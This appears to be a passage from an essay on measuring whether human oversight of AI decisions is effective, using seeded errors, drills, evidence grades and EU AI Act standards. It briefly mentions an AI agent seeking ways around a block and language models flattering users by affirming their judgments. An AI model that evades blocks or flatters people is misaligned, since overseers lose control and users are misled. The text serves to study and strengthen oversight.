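The organisation has to define the safe state before the drill, because stopping a system does not always make the situation safe. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger. An insurer that halts its system still needs someone to approve urgent treatment, so its drill should continue until people are handling those claims by hand.

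The insurer can avoid harming patients by simulating the fault on a copy of the system with invented claims, as long as the supervisor's screen looks the same as usual. Someone who knows about the drill should be ready to call it off in a real emergency. But a test on a copy can't show whether the button is connected to the live system, so the insurer also has to press the real button at a quiet time.

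Drills should sometimes take place at night or when the usual manager is away. But they test only the faults that somebody thought to simulate, and an AI agent that looks for a way around a block may be harder to stop than a claims system. A few successes also don't prove much, since ten successful drills in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 26 percent.

### When the right answer is unknown or failures are too rare

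All of these methods except the time calculation depend on knowing what should have happened. People disagree about that for some decisions, such as whether an outcome is fair. Langer and colleagues warn in their paper on compliance testing that without testable standards, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight. The insurer should therefore choose its definition of fairness before it sees the results.

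For questions such as whether a treatment is medically necessary, several doctors could judge the same claims independently. If they agree on 85 percent, the insurer can plant clear mistakes in those claims and measure how many the reviewer catches. For the other 15 percent, it can check whether the reviewer disagrees with the doctors more often than the doctors disagree with each other. It could also give different reviewers claims that are identical except for the patient's sex. If they regularly approve refusals for women but override them for men, something is wrong, even if nobody knows which decision is right.

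An overseer's own decisions are a poor standard for measuring that overseer's effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. If the evaluator is also the overseer, any mistake that person overlooks will count as a success for both the system and the oversight.

Very rare failures cause a different problem, because there may be no cases to learn from. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, call accidents "the most interesting and least useful objects of investigation", because each one is so complex that it fits many explanations. They would rather have researchers directly observe ordinary work, which happens every day. At the insurer, an observer could see whether reviewers open the patient's file when the queue is long, and what they do when they are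 unsure.

The insurer can also plant rare failures. Suppose its system might, once in a million claims, refuse a treatment the patient needs to survive. Waiting for real examples would take decades, but the insurer could plant 60 such refusals over a year or two. If the reviewers catch all of them, they would probably stop at least 95 percent of the real ones too, as long as the planted refusals are as hard to spot. This would show roughly how much the reviewers reduce the danger, but the insurer would still need another way to estimate how often the system makes such a mistake.

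## What evidence should a human-in-the-loop claim have to show?

Langer, Lazar and Baum expect tests of compliance with the AI Act to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments with overseers. Their sample checklist items closely follow Article 14. One is that someone has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI outputs too much. An auditor could tick this off after seeing a training slide, although such warnings may not change how people use the AI. Langer and colleagues point out that auditors could keep adding items forever, such as required skills or maximum shift lengths, and each would still describe the conditions for oversight instead of its effect.

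Experiments measure the effect, but a result from one workplace may not hold in another, and it can take several studies to find out which kind of explanation helps overseers most. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that an auditor runs an experiment only when a checklist gives no clear verdict. This would save money, but it would miss some of the worst cases, because a nominal reviewer with a medical licence, a training certificate and a working override button would clearly pass the checklist. It would be better to decide whether an experiment is necessary based on the stakes.

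### What the technical standards cover

Companies that follow a recognised European standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers, so the standard's wording matters. When AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, revised its guide to human oversight in December 2025, the planned standard still combined oversight with logging and transparency. Oversight now has its own draft, which DIN, the German standards institute, published in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and opened for comments until 7 October.

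DIN's listing of the draft's table of contents includes a clause on "Testing for automation bias", separate from one on awareness of the bias. This goes beyond Article 14, which requires only that providers enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier consider that awareness requirement hard to enforce. A testing requirement might be easier to enforce, but it could call for a measured catch rate or only a record that somebody ran a test. According to the British Standards Institution's page on the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard isn't specific to any sector, so it could hardly set one catch rate for both brain scans and job applications. It is also meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, while the reviewer's workload depends on the employer.

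The international counterpart is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which reached the draft stage in November 2025. It applies to all types of organisation, but because it offers guidance, it is a weak basis for rejecting a human-in-the-loop claim.

AESIA's guide, which isn't binding either, proposes the most concrete test. The provider would build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. An insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose, for example, and the doctor would have to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The deployer would use this mode before launch and in training.

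AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because a forced error in live use could cause a real one. That fear is reasonable, but people who know they are in a test may be unusually alert. The radiologists Evans and colleagues studied missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. There are also ways to plant errors in live work without letting them reach a patient. In AESIA's list of documents a company could keep as evidence, the entry for forced errors covers manuals that describe the mode but doesn't mention how many errors people caught, so a company could complete it without ever running a test.

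### A template for describing oversight

Before anyone can test an oversight arrangement, they need to know who does what. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording this. One part describes the task, its risks, the AI system's known weaknesses, and the people who use the system. Another describes the goals of oversight, the overseers' skills and authority, and the rules they work under. A third covers how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. Organisations can complete the oversight part separately for the people who handle individual cases, those who look for patterns over weeks or months, and those who enforce laws and contracts.

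The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, where software scores recordings of job interviews, writing down the roles showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In the insulin example, patients oversee their own pumps, and have to judge their own mental state as well as the accuracy of the sensor. Low blood sugar can cause confusion, so a patient may be least able to intervene just when the pump has delivered too much insulin.

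The template can expose gaps like these, but the people who complete it are describing how oversight is supposed to work. In the example about head scans, the outcomes include "safe diagnostic decisions for individual patients", with no figure for how many of the AI's errors radiologists catch. The example lists time pressure, interruptions and high workload as constraints, but doesn't show whether they keep radiologists from noticing a bleed that the software missed.

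A completed template is still a good guide to what needs testing. The head-scan example lists situations in which the AI may do badly, such as when the patient moved during the scan, has had surgery or has calcium deposits in the brain. A hospital should include such scans when it seeds errors.

### Five grades of evidence

The grades below are a synthesis of the research and cases discussed so far. No regulator or standards body has adopted them, and others might reasonably set the boundaries between grades differently.

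| Grade | Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | A written job assignment | A named person has the job of reviewing these decisions | Decisions take effect without reaching that person, or nobody covers nights and holidays |
| Equipped | Workload figures, access records and overrides that managers let stand | The reviewer has the time, information and authority to catch this kind of error | Reviews too short for reading the file, a summary in place of the file, or managers who punish overrides |
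| Tested | Seeded errors and cases known to be correct | In tests, reviewers caught a stated share of these errors and wrongly stopped a stated share of correct outputs | Reviewers stop wrong outputs hardly more often than correct ones, or the seeded errors prove easier than real ones |
| Effective | A randomised trial or blind audit of real decisions | Fewer people suffer this harm than under a stated alternative | No improvement in a comparison large enough to detect one that matters |
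| Confirmed | Repeated results, some of them from outsiders | The benefit has lasted, and independent testers have found it too | A later fall in performance, outsiders who can't reproduce the result, or a major change without a new test |

An organisation can skip a grade if it has better evidence. A trial that finds fewer wrong refusals still has value even if nobody planted errors beforehand to see whether reviewers would catch them. But good results on a planted-error test don't establish that oversight is effective in use, because reviewers' false alarms can do more harm than their catches prevent.

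Every human-in-the-loop claim should name the harm the reviewer is supposed to prevent, because someone who reliably catches billing errors may never consider whether a patient needs the treatment. It should also give the baseline for comparison, the catch rate and false-alarm rate with their uncertainty, and the date of the last test. An organisation that has never run a test should write "not measured".

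For instance, the insurer might say that its reviewers look for wrong refusals of treatment, and that it compares their work with the AI system deciding alone. It might report that in tests between March and May 2026, they caught 48 of 60 seeded errors (80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 68 to 88) and wrongly stopped 10 of 200 correct recommendations (5 percent, with an interval from 3 to 9). At the unfavourable ends of both intervals, reviewers are about 3 times as likely to approve a correct recommendation as a wrong one, and at the favourable ends about 8 times. Unlike the statement that "a doctor reviews every decision", these results are good evidence that the reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, although the insurer still doesn't know exactly how good they are.

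### How much evidence is enough?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the evidence for those measures should be too. If software sorts customer emails and a mistake delays someone by a day, the organisation need only show that a reviewer is assigned and equipped. If the software refuses medical treatment or ranks job applicants, the organisation should test its reviewers before launch and compare real outcomes within, say, a year. If a mistake could kill someone, outsiders should confirm the results, and human review should not be the main safeguard.

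The stakes also determine how large a test has to be. Suppose 52 of the 1,040 mistakes the insurer's system makes in a year are refusals of urgent treatment, and the insurer decides that no more than about five may get past its reviewers. The reviewers then need to catch at least 90 percent of such refusals. Reviewers who fell just short of that rate would still catch all 29 refusals in a seeded test a little less than 5 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 29). The insurer therefore needs at least about 29 seeded refusals to support the claim, and the reviewers have to catch them all. If they miss one, the insurer needs 46 in total.

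Someone still has to decide whether five is acceptable, and an insurer shouldn't make that moral and political choice alone. But a regulator can challenge a published number more easily than a promise of "meaningful" review.

### The claims reviewer

If ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds per claim is right, Cigna's doctors were assigned to review claims but not equipped to do it. The invented insurer's effective reviewer is harder to judge. This reviewer catches 48 of 60 realistic seeded errors at 2.4 minutes per claim, which is evidently enough time for errors of that kind. A careful doctor might say that reading a file takes six minutes, but a fair test should count for more than that estimate. The insurer should check that the seeded errors weren't too easy, and if they weren't, it can leave the workload alone.

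The reviewer can pass this test and still do harm. If overrides are final, the false alarms outweigh the catches, so the insurer can't claim its reviewer is effective. If a second doctor correctly decides every claim the reviewer stops, only the 4 missed mistakes remain.

To check whether the doctors are improving on the system, an outside panel would need to judge only about 16 claims a week, because the insurer's final decision differs from the AI's recommendation only where the second doctor has agreed with an override. The panel could judge these claims without knowing who had decided what. To reach the confirmed grade, the insurer would have to repeat the tests after major updates and let someone else choose the seeded errors.

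### The radiologist

When a hospital gives its radiologists software for finding bleeding on head scans, the natural comparison is with radiologists working alone, because that is what the hospital would otherwise have used. The radiologists have information independent of the software, since they see the scan itself and can look up the patient's history. Whether they are equipped to oversee it then depends mostly on whether they have enough time and know the software's weaknesses.

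The harm is hard to define because this kind of software also reorders the queue, putting suspicious scans first. If it misses a bleed, the scan may wait behind less urgent ones, and a radiologist who finds the bleed three hours later has caught the error too late. The hospital should therefore measure what share of the bleeds missed by the software radiologists find within a set time. It should report separately on scans the software wrongly flagged, since those errors lead to unnecessary treatment and take up time that other patients need.

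The evidence is stronger in breast screening. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers, with a similar rate of false positives and 44 percent less reading work. This is strong evidence that radiologists and AI together can do better than the usual arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how far the radiologists protected women from the AI's mistakes. A hospital could cite it to support using AI, but not to support the claim that human review makes the AI safe.

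### The developer who approves an agent's actions

A company that sells a coding agent may say that nothing runs without the user's approval. That approval should prevent destructive commands, such as one that deletes the only copy of a database. An automated check that blocks such commands is a sensible comparison.

Asking the developer for approval assigns them the job of oversight but doesn't necessarily equip them to do it. The Internet Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) announces a discussion of a primer by Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, who drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the announcement, approval prompts and pause buttons work only if users can recognise a mistake and intervene before its consequences spread. A developer who sees a command to delete a folder, but not what is in it, can't tell whether the command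 is a mistake.

Anthropic reported an experiment that tested this claim. The testers' catch rate was about 14 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 16, and they added almost nothing to the automated check. Approval therefore offered little protection under those conditions, although it could still be true that nothing runs without approval.

The same company could make a better-supported claim about a different kind of review. Users seem to read the agent's plans, since they reject many of them. To measure how well users catch dangerous plans, the company could plant a dangerous step in some plans in a test environment and count how many users find it. If users did well, the company could say that they check plans effectively and that software checks individual commands.

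### Can small organisations afford this?

Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without a compliance department won't know whether they are obeying the law, and may give up on useful AI systems as a result. Tests could add to this burden. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each claim can read 60 seeded claims in six hours, but somebody also has to write the claims, check them and keep them away from real patients.

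Testing a reviewer with planted mistakes is also statistically harder when there are few cases. A clinic that reviews 20 AI recommendations a week, 2 percent of them wrong, sees a real mistake every two or three weeks. Planting 60 mistakes in a year would make them almost four times as common, which could make the reviewer more willing to object than usual. If ten similar clinics share the test, each has to plant only six a year, and mistakes become less than a third more common. The result would be an average across the clinics and could hide one very bad reviewer, but it would still be far better than nothing. The software's provider could organise the tests, as in AESIA's proposal, though it would have a reason to choose mistakes that are easy to spot.

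A small organisation that can't afford to measure its oversight can claim less. A shop that uses AI to answer customers can truthfully say that an employee reads the replies and that nobody has measured how many mistakes she catches. Where the stakes are too high for that, cost is a poor excuse for not measuring, just as it would be for a small airline that skipped its inspections.

### Training reviewers to pass the test

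People and companies will prepare for a test once it affects their jobs or licences. This preparation is useful if reviewers practise on realistic errors and get better at finding real ones. But they may instead learn to recognise the test errors, as airport screeners can learn to recognise the pictures in an image library. A provider could also adjust its software so that forced errors look slightly odd, making them easier to spot.

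The insurer can check for this by comparing two catch rates, one from seeded errors and one from blind audits of real approvals. If the seeded rate climbs from 80 to 95 percent over a year while the audited rate stays at 80, reviewers have probably learned to recognize the seeded errors. Confirming such a gap takes a large audit. It is easier to replace the seeded errors regularly, ideally with real mistakes that earlier reviewers approved and that were discovered only on appeal.

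### Catastrophes too rare to observe

No organisation can show that its overseers are effective against a disaster that has never happened, so the higher grades may be out of reach for the worst harms. Planting failures for reviewers to find can provide partial evidence. If reviewers catch all of 299 planted failures, their true catch rate for similar failures is very probably at least 99 percent. Showing a rate of at least 99.9 percent with the same confidence would require them to catch all of about 3,000.

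The words "failures like those" severely limit this claim, because testers can plant only failures they have thought of. Gaube and colleagues also note that someone may attack the oversight itself. An attacker who knows which errors reviewers miss will choose those, so a catch rate for a random mix of errors no longer applies. In such cases an organisation can honestly say only that its overseers catch certain known failures, and it should rely mainly on limits that don't depend on anyone noticing a failure. Gaube and colleagues suggest something similar for systems of interacting AI agents, where real-time oversight may be infeasible and developers may need to set guardrails before deployment.

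### What if the evidence favours removing the reviewer?

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people are bad at overseeing AI because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the AI's advice when it would help them most. On this view, decision makers who know their own limits should bind themselves in advance to follow the AI.

Himmelreich's advice could be right for a particular task, but only if the AI is better at it and stays better. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who had committed to following the AI after the first ten recordings would have got all of the last ten wrong. A hospital that wants to follow the advice needs the same evidence as one that wants to keep its reviewers, which is a comparison with the AI alone, repeated when the system or the patients change. It also needs a way to notice when the commitment has become dangerous.

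### Reasons for oversight besides fewer errors

Some people would want a human involved even if the AI made fewer mistakes alone. They may think someone should be responsible for serious decisions, that people should be able to contest those decisions, or that it is degrading for a machine to decide a person's fate. These are good reasons even if the human catches few of the AI's mistakes. But an organisation that relies on them is still making factual claims that others can check.

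Responsibility is a prominent concern in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) describes how discussion of human oversight spread from military AI, where one question was who would answer for deaths, to the EU's rules for high-risk systems of all kinds. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), an influential philosophical account, proposes two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires that any outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

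Having a person approve outputs doesn't guarantee either condition. The nominal reviewer barely responds to anything in the file, and may not understand the system well enough for anyone to trace its mistakes to her. A system might also meet both conditions without anyone approving individual decisions, if its designers built it well and accept responsibility for what it does.

An organisation could test for tracking by changing one fact in a claim at a time. The decision should take into account that a patient will go blind without treatment, but it should stay the same if only the patient's sex changes and that has no medical relevance. To test for tracing, an outsider could take 50 harmful decisions and, for each, look for someone who had the knowledge and power to prevent it and who accepts that this was their job. If the search keeps ending at a reviewer who had neither the knowledge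 nor the power, the outsider has found a moral crumple zone, where the nearest person takes the blame for a system they couldn't control.

Contestability is easier to measure. The insurer can measure how many patients know they may appeal, how many do, how long they wait, and how often they succeed. It should also test whether the appeals process separates good appeals from bad ones, for instance by submitting invented appeals against refusals known to be right or wrong. Cigna reportedly expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. If wrongly refused patients appeal at the same rate, even a perfect appeals process corrects 1 wrong refusal in 20. The right to appeal may still help the patients who use it, but the insurer can't claim that it protects the rest.

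Dignity is the hardest to measure, and some people will say that measuring it misses the point. But even when listening hardly ever changes the outcome, as when courts let defendants speak, whether anyone listened is a question of fact. The insurer could check whether reviewers open the patient's letter and whether the decision responds to it. It could also ask patients if they felt that someone had considered their case, but only after telling them accurately what the reviewer did. In-Mind reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI. If patients accept it because they falsely believe a doctor read their file, the insurer has deceived them and failed to respect their dignity.

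In *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), Isabella Banks argues that professionals develop the expertise they need for oversight by working with each other, with developers and with the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken these ties. A convincing output gives a doctor less reason to ask a colleague, and Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49 percent more often than humans did. Her argument here is mainly about preventing harm, so ordinary tests of how often reviewers catch errors apply, but they should cover the whole team, because a reviewer tested alone can't ask anyone for advice. An organisation could also record how often reviewers consult colleagues before and after it introduces AI, and whether developers act on the errors reviewers report.

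In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) finds that overseeing high-risk decision support is too big a task for judges alone. She argues that involving them in a different way would better protect judicial values and fundamental rights. A court making such a claim would need to show which values the judge's involvement protects and how. For example, judges' involvement isn't protecting their independence if they almost never depart from a risk score, even when the defence has shown that the score rests on false information.

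These aims can also conflict with accuracy. If the insurer lets its reviewer's overrides stand because it thinks a person should have the last word, it makes 33 more wrong decisions a week than the system would alone. Some patients might accept that, but the insurer should tell them about the extra errors and not call the arrangement a safety measure. It could also offer every patient whose claim it refuses a conversation with a doctor who can reopen the case. That would give a person the last word where a patient wants one, and leave the other decisions unchanged.
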